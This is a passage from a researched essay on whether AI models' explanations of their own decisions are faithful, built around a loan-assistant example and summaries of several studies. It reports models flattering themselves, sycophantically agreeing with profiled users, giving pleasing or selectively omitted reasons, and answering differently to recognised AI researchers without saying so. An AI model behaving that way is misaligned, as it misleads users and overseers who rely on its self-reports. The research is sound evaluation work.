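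The models chose when to use the tool, and its description suggested using it when strain was high, so some of the ratings might have fallen anyway. That wouldn't explain why models with the tool also reported less strain over the whole session. Szeider allows that the wording may have changed some internal state, which the models then reported faithfully. Even so, a user who took the lower rating as a sign of progress would have been wrong. The models were reporting a state rather than giving reasons for an answer, but an assistant might similarly tell the loan officer that it is "more confident" after a step called "fairness review" that does nothing.

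### Testing explanations by prediction

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a test that measures how much better an observer can predict a model's behaviour with its explanation than without it. The test is a form of counterfactual simulatability and doesn't depend on tricking the model.

The researchers turned each record in seven public datasets into a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave or which group of people a self-driving car should spare. For each question they found a similar one in the same dataset. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two questions differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain. Using existing records avoids a problem with earlier tests, whose invented variations sometimes described patients who made no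 medical sense.

Eighteen models answered the questions and explained their answers. Five language models then acted as predictors. Each saw the original question, the model's answer and the similar question, and predicted the model's answer to the latter, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers scored the difference as *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

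NSG divides the improvement in prediction accuracy by the largest improvement possible. A value of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, zero means that they made no difference, and a negative value means that they made predictions worse. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or an NSG of about 35 per cent.

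| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Cases where all five predictors were wrong despite the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

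All 18 models had a positive NSG, ranging from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The smallest models scored lowest, but beyond a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest. For the Qwen models, the short explanation written for the user helped predictors more than the much longer chain of thought did.

Part of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the predictors, which tended to predict a different answer whenever the question changed. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39 per cent of the time without the explanation and 20 per cent with it. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of explanations, and it would be one for a reader with the same bias. But predictors that were already more accurate without explanations gained less. Accuracy rose by about 5 points for the two strongest and by 11 or 12 for the others,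 which closed a little under a quarter of the gap for the strong predictors and about a third for the weak ones. These figures don't show how much a human reader would gain.

The averages also include some failures. NSG was 42.8 per cent on the diabetes questions but only 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas, where the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored −30.4 per cent. The negative score means that predictions of that model's moral choices were less accurate with its explanations than without them.

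In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It continued, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice in the second case, and would not have known that the sex of the pedestrians mattered.

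Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The label is a little strong, because it includes cases where they would have been wrong anyway. Some errors also arise because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers calculated that an ideal predictor, which always chose Qwen3-32B's most likely answer, would have an NSG of 77.8 per cent. The explanations achieved 35.6 per cent, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall. A fully faithful explanation would mention that the model might answer differently next time, but the researchers never saw one that did.

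### Borrowed explanations

An explanation might improve predictions about a model even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. The explanation could just list sensible considerations that most models would weigh the same way. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
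|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, the model's own explanation was better than a replacement written by another model, even a stronger one. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a particular employee would leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited the employee's short length of service, while Sonnet cited a combination of salary, position, age and education. When the researchers increased the employee's education and length of service, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors got the answer right with the model's own explanation and wrong with the other model's.

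Some of this advantage could come from a model's access to the reasoning it has just written, which another model can't see. But the Gemma models, which don't write out such reasoning, also had a small advantage. The researchers take this as evidence of a genuine introspection effect.

A model's own explanation helped only slightly more than a borrowed one, which provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit. If the bank's assistant were like these models, the officer could predict its ratings nearly as well by asking a rival bank's assistant to explain its own high-risk rating of the application. He may not care where the help comes from, but a tailored self-explanation is supposed to convey something true about this particular assistant, and on this evidence, most of what helps him isn't specific to it.

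### Asking a model how it behaves

The officer might also ask about the assistant's general tendencies, such as whether it changes its rating when an applicant argues or treats older applicants less favourably. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar published a study of how well models answer such questions about themselves. It covered nine tests of behaviour, including demographic bias, lying under pressure, breaking rules to complete a task and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers tested six smaller models and three frontier models, and counted each frontier model twice, with and without reasoning, which made 12 entries.

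The researchers first measured how often each model showed a given behaviour in different situations. When they tested whether models give in to users, the situations were exam subjects, such as law or chemistry, and they counted how often the model dropped a right answer after the user insisted on a wrong one. They then had the model predict its own rate for each subject. The score was the correlation, *r*, between the predicted and measured rates. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and close to zero if the two are unrelated.

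| Source of the prediction | Average *r* |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same questions, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves from the exact questions, averaged | 0.35 |
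| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Models' unaided descriptions of their own tendencies were almost useless for predicting their behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to the user on any subject, although it did. Showing models the exact test questions helped, but asking what AI agents in general would do, rather than what they themselves would do, worked about as well. The two results, 0.24 and 0.28, differed by less than the margin of error.

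The figure of 0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because averaging many predictions cancels out their individual errors. A fairer test is whether each model's predictions match its own behaviour better than they match other models' behaviour. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. If they reflected real self-knowledge, the difference should be much larger than 0.02.

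Some behaviours follow much the same pattern across models, which leaves little for a model to know about itself in particular. Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard, so only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in their accuracy is specific to each model. The share is about 97 per cent for breaking an airline's policy while handling customers' bookings, so a failure to predict that behaviour is stronger evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge. But the models in that test saw only the start of a long interaction, and a model might know itself fairly well and still fail to foresee where a conversation will lead.

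The test of demographic bias is the closest to the loan assistant because it includes loan decisions. It measures how the share of favourable decisions changes with the applicant's age, sex and race. The correlation between models' descriptions of their own bias and their measured bias was −0.11. When the models saw the exact cases, it rose to 0.26, the same as for AI agents in general. If the officer asks the assistant whether it treats older applicants less favourably, he should ignore the answer and test the assistant on pairs of applications that differ only in age.

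The one reliable effect of putting "you" in the question was to make the answer more flattering. In the six tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the rates they predicted for AI agents in general. When they had the exact questions, the difference was still 0.09. In the knowledge test, where a high score is good, models predicted higher scores for themselves. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

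The frontier models were not clearly better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. Their correlations were 0.02 higher, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Some of them behaved so well in the tests of harmful behaviour that there was no variation to predict. The study also can't fully separate a model that doesn't know how it behaves from one that gives a misleading answer. That difference would matter a great deal to a developer, but the officer would get an unreliable answer in either case.

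### How both results can hold

Mayne and colleagues find that self-explanations contain useful information about a model's decisions, while Blandfort and Pawar find that self-descriptions are generic. The two studies measured different things. Mayne and colleagues had models explain an answer they had just given, and tested the explanation on close variations of the same question. This is like the officer asking, "Why did you rate this application as high-risk?" Blandfort and Pawar had models predict how often they would behave in a given way across many situations, which is more like asking, "How often do you change a rating when the applicant argues?"

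Blandfort and Pawar suggest why the second question may be harder. When a model answers a prompt, the features that determine the answer are present in the computation that produces it, so an explanation could in principle draw on them. But a rate is a pattern across many separate answers, so no single computation contains it, and the model can't look it up unless it has a record of its past behaviour. The same applies to people, who might remember why they refused a particular favour but not how often they refuse favours. This reading fits the results, though neither study tested it directly.

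It also fits a result from Mayne and colleagues, who found that NSG for Qwen3-32B fell steadily as they allowed one, three and then five features of the original question to change. An explanation of the applicant's rating may therefore help the officer with an application that differs only in income, but it probably won't help much with one from a self-employed farmer with a different history, employer and loan.

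The two studies also agree more than their titles suggest. Both compared what a model says about itself with what other models would say, and both found only a small difference. The scores aren't on the same scale, so one can't convert a 3-point difference in NSG into a correlation. But both studies suggest that a model's account of itself mostly describes how models like it behave. Mayne and colleagues add good evidence that, for a specific answer, a small part of the account is particular to the model itself.

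### Whether training helps

If models learn to describe themselves only when they are rewarded for it, the obvious remedy is to train them on true descriptions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, from November 2025, tried this with three kinds of question. One kind was about the effect of hints like those Anthropic had studied. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed it. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these changes.

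Before training, Qwen got the whole answer right 8.9 per cent of the time. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, but the answer actually changed in about half. After training, Qwen was right 83.4 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, reached only 58.1 per cent, so Qwen had some advantage in explaining itself.

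The other two kinds of question concerned the model's internals. In one, the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations with activations from a different sentence and had the trained copy predict the effect on the answer. It was right 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for Llama and 5.0 per cent for Qwen without training. In the other, they trained models to describe what sort of text activates a particular internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama did better than Qwen and a much larger Llama model, although the larger model came close on features like those in the training data.

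These questions already mention the likely cause of the model's answer, as in "Would your answer change without the hint?", whereas the applicant will just ask why she was refused. Doi and colleagues tested a more open question, although on much simpler tasks and with two older models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B. Each model classified a short text, for instance as positive or negative, and then had to name the most important word. The researchers blanked out that word and checked whether the classification changed.

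The training examples were created by blanking out each word in turn and recording which one most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. For the larger model on the positive-or-negative task, training raised the share of explanations that passed the check from 14.0 to 25.5 per cent. Even the training examples passed only 30.4 per cent of the time, because blanking out one word often isn't enough to change a classification. Training the models on correct classifications instead made little difference to their explanations, so the benefit came from learning about their own behaviour.

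A model trained to name important words also became better at rewriting a text to reverse its own classification of it, a task it wasn't trained on. But on one task, the smaller model's explanations became less faithful, and improvements in rewriting or blanking out text mostly didn't carry over to new tasks.

Training creates a further problem, because it changes the model. If the bank trains the assistant on accurate descriptions of last month's ratings, the assistant may start to rate applications differently, and its descriptions will then be out of date. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour they had been trained on, but that behaviour also shifted, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training. They didn't get better at predicting other kinds of behaviour.

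Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way round the problem in a narrow setting. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for behaving differently from the original model:

training objective = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty reduced the change in the model's behaviour but didn't eliminate it, so in some cases the original explanation was now wrong. In those cases, the model's explanations mostly matched its new behaviour rather than what it had been taught. With λ at zero, they matched the old model better.

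The researchers tested this on three tasks. In the task with exam hints, the explanations matched the new behaviour in 79 per cent of the conflicting cases. The second task used stories from a web forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Models tend to judge the author more kindly when the story is in the first person, so the researchers asked Qwen whether the wording would change its verdict. Its explanations matched its new behaviour in 82 per cent of the conflicting cases. The third task used requests from users in a stated role, such as a fiction writer, and the researchers asked Qwen whether it would still refuse, or still comply, if the role were left out. Its explanations matched its new behaviour in 63 per cent of the conflicting cases.

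This last task is particularly relevant to user modelling, because the model was explaining how information about the user affected its reply. A loan assistant that could do this could tell the applicant whether it would have answered differently if she had not said she was an accountant. But this task was also the hardest of the three, and 63 per cent is not far above chance when choosing between two explanations.

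Guo and colleagues swapped activations between pairs of exam questions to test whether the explanations drew on the same computation as the answers. Swaps that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is better evidence of introspection than accuracy alone, because there would be no reason to expect such a link in a model that had only memorised plausible explanations.

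The explanations also stayed accurate for behaviour the model learned separately. The researchers taught it to answer nonsense questions about invented subjects, without explaining any of the answers, and it then correctly predicted how a hint would affect its answers to these questions 90.5 per cent of the time. If this holds more widely, developers won't have to write new explanations every time they change a model. So far, each model has learned to answer one kind of question about one kind of cue, and nobody knows whether broader training would work as well.

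### What this means for tailoring

The formal accounts of explanation assumed a speaker who knows the truth and only has to choose how to convey it. The earlier loan example can show what happens without that assumption. The applicant thought three reasons equally likely, the plain sentence convinced her completely, and jargon left her belief at 1/3. Let *p* be the probability that the reason the assistant gives is the true one. If she believes whatever she understands, then

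expected belief in the true reason = P(plain sentence) × *p* + P(jargon) × 1/3

The assistant used the plain sentence with probability 0.622 if it recognised her as an applicant, and 0.354 if it mistook her for an officer.

| Probability that the stated reason is true | Applicant recognised | Applicant mistaken for an officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
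| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Modelling the applicant correctly has a benefit of 0.18 when the assistant always knows its reasons, but no benefit when it identifies them no better than a random guess, because tailoring an explanation can't make up for self-knowledge the assistant lacks. If the assistant does worse than guessing, the applicant is better off with jargon she can't follow, because it at least doesn't convince her of something false.

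It may be able to acquire some of that knowledge, though, which is the aim of the co-discovery that Kim and colleagues propose. With a loan rating, this could be quite simple. If the applicant says that her rent should count, the assistant could run her application again with eleven years of rent listed as credit and tell her whether the rating changed, so that its answer rests on a test rather than on introspection. It should do this in a separate session so that the conversation doesn't influence the result, as Doi and colleagues did when they checked their models' explanations.

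A user model would be useful here even if the assistant knew nothing about itself, because it would help the assistant choose what to test. An assistant that had noticed the applicant's mistake about rent would try the application with and without it. For the officer, who worries about fairness, it might change the postcode. The applicant and the officer would each learn something true about the assistant that answered their own question.

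The results from Blandfort and Pawar partly support this approach. Models predicted their behaviour better when they could see records of it, with the correlation rising from 0.04 to 0.19. But a separate model with the same records reached 0.28, and models did no better with their own records than with another model's. The useful information was in the records, so the officer might do better to discuss the assistant's past ratings with a different system. Agentic interpretability appeals largely because the model under study takes part in the investigation, but these results don't show that it is better suited to this than another model would be.

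Hypothetical cases also need care. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model invent new scenarios from a description of each test, then measured how the models behaved in them. Behaviour in the invented scenarios correlated with behaviour in the real tests at only 0.14. An officer who explores the assistant's behaviour through made-up applicants could therefore get a clear but misleading picture. It would be better to start from real past applications and change one or two details at a time.

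## What tailoring does to the truth of an explanation

If tailoring works, the loan officer and the applicant will get different explanations of the same rating. Both explanations can be faithful even if they differ in detail, vocabulary and what they include, but not if they lead their readers to contradictory predictions about the assistant.

This suggests a test, which borrows its altered questions from counterfactual simulatability:

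1. Collect the accounts of one decision that the system gave to two users.
2. Write a set of altered cases, such as the same application with a higher income.
3. For each case, work out what each user would expect the system to do, given the account and what that user already knows. "No idea" is an acceptable answer.
4. Look for a case where the two users expect opposite things. If there is one, at least one of the accounts is false.

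Anyone with the transcripts can run this check without access to the system. But passing it proves little, because two people who hear the same false reason will agree with each other. A full test of faithfulness must also compare their expectations with what the system does.

### Four versions of one rating

Suppose the assistant follows a simple points rule, though no real language model would follow one so neatly. An application gets five points if the oldest open credit account is less than 24 months old, three for a missed payment in the past year, and two for an income under £30,000. Five points or more means high risk. The applicant has one credit card, which is 14 months old, no missed payments and an income of £26,000. She therefore gets seven points. The officer hears the whole rule, and the applicant hears one of four shorter versions.

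| What the applicant hears | Altered application | What she expects | What the officer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification: "Your credit card is too new." | Her card is ten years old | Low risk | Low risk (2 points) |
| Omission of the deciding factor: "Your income counted against you." | Her income is £40,000 | Low risk | High risk (5 points) |
| Analogy: "Credit is like a driving licence. The longer you have had it, the more we trust you." | She has had cards for ten years, but last month she closed the old one and opened another | Low risk | High risk (7 points) |
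| Pleasing reason: "The bank is being strict with everyone this month." | The same application next month | Low risk | High risk (7 points) |

Only the simplification passes. It leaves out the cut-off, so she can't predict the rating with a 20-month-old card, while the officer expects it to be high-risk. She knows less than he does, but her understanding doesn't contradict his.

Every word of the explanation is true, since her income did add two points, but it fails because of what it leaves out. She will naturally assume the reason she hears decided the matter, and she may spend the next six months looking for a better-paid job that would still leave her with five points.

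The analogy gets most cases right, including the ten-year-old card. It fails if she closes the card, because a licence keeps ageing in a drawer but closing a card resets the count of years. She might well close it if she thinks having less credit looks responsible. Adding "but keep this card open" would fix the explanation.

The pleasing reason fails the test because it is false. But the test covers only the account, not the assistant's motive for giving it. If the applicant were embarrassed about her income and the assistant told her about the card to spare her feelings, she would hear the true deciding factor and the account would pass. If the next applicant were embarrassed about his card, the same assistant might give him a false reason. An assistant that picks reasons by how welcome they are will sometimes pick a true one, so detecting the problem requires checking the accounts it gives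 to many users.

### Whether selection always misleads

The simplification may have passed only because of the case in the table. The applicant hears only about her card. As Grice pointed out, people assume that a helpful speaker mentions whatever matters, so she concludes that missed payments don't count. A year later her card is 26 months old, but she has missed a payment. She expects a low-risk rating but gets a high-risk one, with three points for the missed payment and two for her income. Any account shorter than the full rule leaves something out, and someone will assume that what it omits doesn't matter. Nobody can state the full rule of a language model, so by this argument every explanation of such a model misleads someone.

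A reply is that we can judge a selection by the questions the user will need to answer. The applicant wants to know what to do before she applies again, so the altered cases should cover what might change for her in the next year, such as closing the card, missing a payment or changing jobs. By that standard, "Your credit card is too new" is slightly too short, but adding "Keep it open, and don't miss any payments before you reapply" is enough. She doesn't need to predict how the assistant would rate a farmer with three mortgages, although the officer might need to.

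This reply seems right to me only with a condition attached.

 

Someone has to choose the questions before the assistant writes its explanation, or the assistant could favour questions that its explanation happens to answer well. The choice of questions also depends on the user model. If the assistant thinks the applicant wants to reapply when she wants to complain about discrimination, it will leave out what she needs. The objection therefore still partly holds, but an experiment can at least test whether the explanation misleads her about anything she will rely on.

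### The same questions from different people

AI models describe themselves differently to different people. In *User awareness in frontier models* (Transluce, August 2026), Zhong and colleagues asked Claude the same questions while changing who appeared to be asking. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which gives the model the user's account email address. They also named the working folder after the user and added a memory file with the user's name and professional background.

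They used 280 identities in four equal groups. One group was well-known people in AI, including 23 safety researchers. The others were invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from outside AI, and invented members of the US public, who served as the baseline. In each task, they asked the model roughly 100 questions under each identity.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to predict its own behaviour in dilemmas. In one of these, an agent has just enough food vouchers for the families enrolled in a scheme, and a starving person who isn't enrolled asks for one. Claude first said whether it was likely to hand over a voucher, then how confident it was in that prediction.

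Claude's confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with well-known AI figures than with the general public. The drop was smaller with invented colleagues at the same organisations. It also varied widely between the well-known figures. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had sought this treatment, and they think it is almost certainly an accident of training.

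Other tasks showed related changes. Claude estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions as 1.5 points lower for the well-known AI figures. It was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. Refusals hardly changed for the group as a whole.

The effect isn't limited to Claude. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, this time naming the user in the model's instructions. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. But the people who produce the largest shifts vary by model. When the researchers ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, produced the largest shift and Askell the 45th largest.

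Claude's reasoning almost never mentioned the user's identity or a suspicion of being tested. The researchers used a second model to check 14,066 trials, mostly with the identities that had produced the most extreme results. It found a reference to the user's identity in 118 trials (0.84 per cent) and a suspicion of being tested in 213 (1.5 per cent). For Sonnet, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit some mentions. But most of the drop in confidence remained when they switched reasoning off, so the drop doesn't seem to depend on anything the model writes before it answers.

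Some older models referred to the user more often in their reasoning traces. GLM-4.6 did so in 64 per cent of its traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 per cent, compared with under 3 per cent for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63 per cent.

Stating a user's expertise had a different effect from naming a famous person. When the memory file described an unknown user as someone who tests Claude for misaligned behaviour, confidence fell by 3.8 points, but Claude mentioned the user or the possibility of a test far more often in its reasoning. With reasoning off, confidence fell by only 1.7 points.

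The consistency test applies to these results because the user plays no part in the voucher dilemma, so who the user is shouldn't affect what Claude would do in it. If Claude gives two people the same answer but tells one it is 90 per cent confident and the other 85 per cent, the two figures can't both be right. The study doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because it recorded Claude's stated confidence but not what Claude did in a real case. Askell may even be getting the better estimate, given how badly models predicted their own behaviour in the experiments by Blandfort and Pawar.

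A point or two of confidence is minor beside those errors, but it matters because people who study models by questioning them are often people the models recognise. A safety researcher who logs in under her own name may get a more hesitant account than the public would. It would be sensible for her to repeat her questions under several ordinary identities and compare the answers, since the model's reasoning is unlikely to reveal the difference. This is harder in agentic interpretability, which depends on the model learning about its user, so she can vary the user model but can't remove it.

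### Agreement with users the model knows

Researchers have done much more work on whether information about a user increases *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Most of this work concerns advice and factual claims, not self-explanations. But an assistant that tells the applicant what she wants to hear about her own conduct might also do so when it explains its rating.

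The most realistic data come from the two-week study of everyday conversations that MIT described. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for their ordinary queries, about 90 per student. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a web forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile summarizing those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

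| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles had a large effect on three models, but they came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for much of the effect. Long conversations unrelated to the user also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, so some of the increase comes from long context itself. The GPT 5.1 results show that the increase isn't inevitable.

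Agreement is often appropriate, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted it only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages to tempt models into agreeing with particular invented users, and tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

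Their controls help to explain why. A profile of the wrong person made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points. When that conversation came between the right profile and the message, the rate rose by only 2.42 points overall. The profile's content and position therefore both matter. The researchers describe the experiment as a stress test, so the 6.97 points are not an estimate of how often this happens to real users.

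Personalisation can also make a model gentler with users and readier to challenge their assumptions. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared the replies nine models gave with and without a description of an invented user. A judge model decided which reply in each pair showed more of a given quality, so 50 per cent means no difference. On personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 65.8 per cent of pairs, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8 per cent.

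In debates the opposite happened, and the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4 per cent of pairs. On factual exam questions, personalisation didn't systematically increase sycophancy. The models changed their exam answers because the user objected, whoever the user was. These results suggest that a change of tone, which would pass the consistency test, doesn't always bring a change of position, which could fail it.

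### Accuracy when the history is irrelevant

A user's history can also lead a model to make factual errors. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) paired the chat histories of 500 users with factual questions that resembled something in the history but couldn't be answered from it. The more history the prompt contained, the less accurate the models became.

They also had small language models play students who learned facts from larger ones. Students whose teacher had a user's chat history scored 10.5 per cent lower on average than students with an ordinary teacher. But the ordinary teacher was told to explain step by step, as if to a beginner, while the other was told to answer concisely from the relevant chat history. The second instruction can lead to mistakes when the history doesn't contain the answer, and a concise teacher may teach less. The experiment shows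 that a badly designed memory feature can do harm, but not how much of that harm comes from knowing about the user.

The loan assistant would make the equivalent mistake if it filled its explanation with things it remembers about the applicant. If she has often written about her overdraft, the assistant might cite it as a reason for the rating, and she would probably find this convincing, even though the rule gives the overdraft no points.

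### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tested whether a model's explanation of its own decision becomes more or less faithful when the model has information about the user. No known study makes this comparison directly. Zhong and colleagues come closest, but they didn't check the models' self-reports against behaviour.

Two benchmarks test related problems. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tests whether the attributes an assistant stores about a user are faithful to what the user has revealed, so it concerns the truth of the user model, not of the self-explanation. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions that invite an assistant to confirm a memory it doesn't have. For example, the applicant might write, "Last week you told me my rent would count," when the assistant had said no such thing. An assistant that agreed would be making a false statement about its own past.

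Researchers could use existing methods to test directly whether tailoring makes explanations less faithful. The assistant would rate an application without any profile, so that information about the user couldn't affect the rating. It would then explain that rating several times, once with no profile and once for each of several users. Predictors would read one explanation each and guess how the assistant would rate the same set of altered applications, as in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues. If predictors who read tailored explanations were less accurate, tailoring would have made the explanations less faithful. If predictors who read explanations for different users made opposite guesses about the same application, the researchers would also know which explanations to examine first.

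## Whether users understand the system better, and how much they trust it

Agentic interpretability aims to help people understand AI systems better, and only people can show whether they do. The readers in such a test should therefore be people, even though language models could fill the role. A good explanation should help the loan officer predict the assistant's next ratings and trust them about as much as their accuracy justifies.

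### How the 2025 proposal would measure understanding

Nobody can inspect a mental model directly, so Kim and colleagues suggest measuring what a person can do with it. They write x for a system's input and y for its output, and define a *concept function* f that gives each pair a value c:

f(x, y) = c

The function f represents whatever the person wants to understand. At the bank, x is an application, y is the assistant's reply, and f could record whether the reply rates the application as high-risk. f could also record whether a model would refuse a request, or whether a particular unit in the network responds to the request.

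In the first of the proposal's two goals, "learn", the person wants to understand a concept that the machine defines. After the conversation, she guesses the value of f for new inputs, and her score is how often she is right. This is a form of simulatability, and the officer could take such a test with applications he has not seen.

In the second, "improve", people define f themselves, for instance as whether a rating agrees with a panel of experienced lenders. The person uses what she has learned to turn the model M into a new version, M′, so that

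average of f(x, M′(x)) is better than average of f(x, M(x)),

while M′ otherwise stays close to M. The last condition stops her from simply replacing M with a better model. In the proposal's example, a model reports that it understands a code base poorly and suggests adding documentation to its instructions.

Predicting what a system will do is a better test of understanding than improving it. If the assistant suggested adding the lending manual to its instructions, the officer could do so and get better ratings without understanding the assistant any better. Kim and colleagues regard knowing how to improve a system as concrete evidence of understanding, but that is convincing only if the person worked out the improvement themselves. They consider the objection that this test might measure only model improvement, and reply that a model's help can supplement any other method of improving it,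 but this doesn't establish what the person has understood.

Both tests share a difficulty, called *human-entangled-in-the-loop* in the proposal. In a conversation, the person's questions help determine the explanation, whereas a heat map is finished before anyone looks at it. One officer might ask about income and learn that it hardly matters, while his colleague asks about postcodes and learns something more troubling. If the colleague then predicts ratings better, that could be because of the assistant, the colleague or a lucky question.

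In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) criticise the proposal because its interpretations depend on the path the conversation took, which they argue makes it hard to reproduce results, run controlled comparisons or isolate causes. They add that the number of possible paths grows too quickly to test them systematically. This criticism is an argument, not an experimental finding, and much of it was already conceded in the proposal.

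Researchers can manage the variation between conversations. Tutoring sessions also vary, but Asher and colleagues could still compare tutoring with fixed explanations by assigning people at random and averaging the results. The variation means that a trial needs more participants, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair. The criticism is stronger when someone relies on a single conversation. An officer who never asked about postcodes can't assure a regulator that the assistant ignores them, and a second officer can't check the first one's conclusions by repeating the conversation.

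### What people predicted after reading self-explanations

Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) reports an experiment close to the "learn" test, though without any conversation or tailoring. The 28 participants were student volunteers, and most used language models often. They saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer to it and a follow-up question. They rated from 1 to 5 their confidence that they could work out GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, guessed that answer, and wrote a sentence or so about how they had decided. In a second phase, they did the same while also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Some explanations were step-by-step reasoning and others were justifications written after the answer.

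The researchers made seven follow-ups to each of 50 starting questions. Three language models wrote one follow-up each, and the other four came from controlled changes based on Grice's principles of conversation, such as replacing "all" with "some". Each row of the table except the last covers 100 predictions per phase.

| How the follow-up question was made | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
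|---|---|---|
| Adding relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replacing a key word with a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% |
| Strengthening or weakening a word such as "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Changing the conditions with an "if" clause | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two points amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, so the data are compatible with no gain. The differences between question types are even less certain, since the largest gain is six answers.

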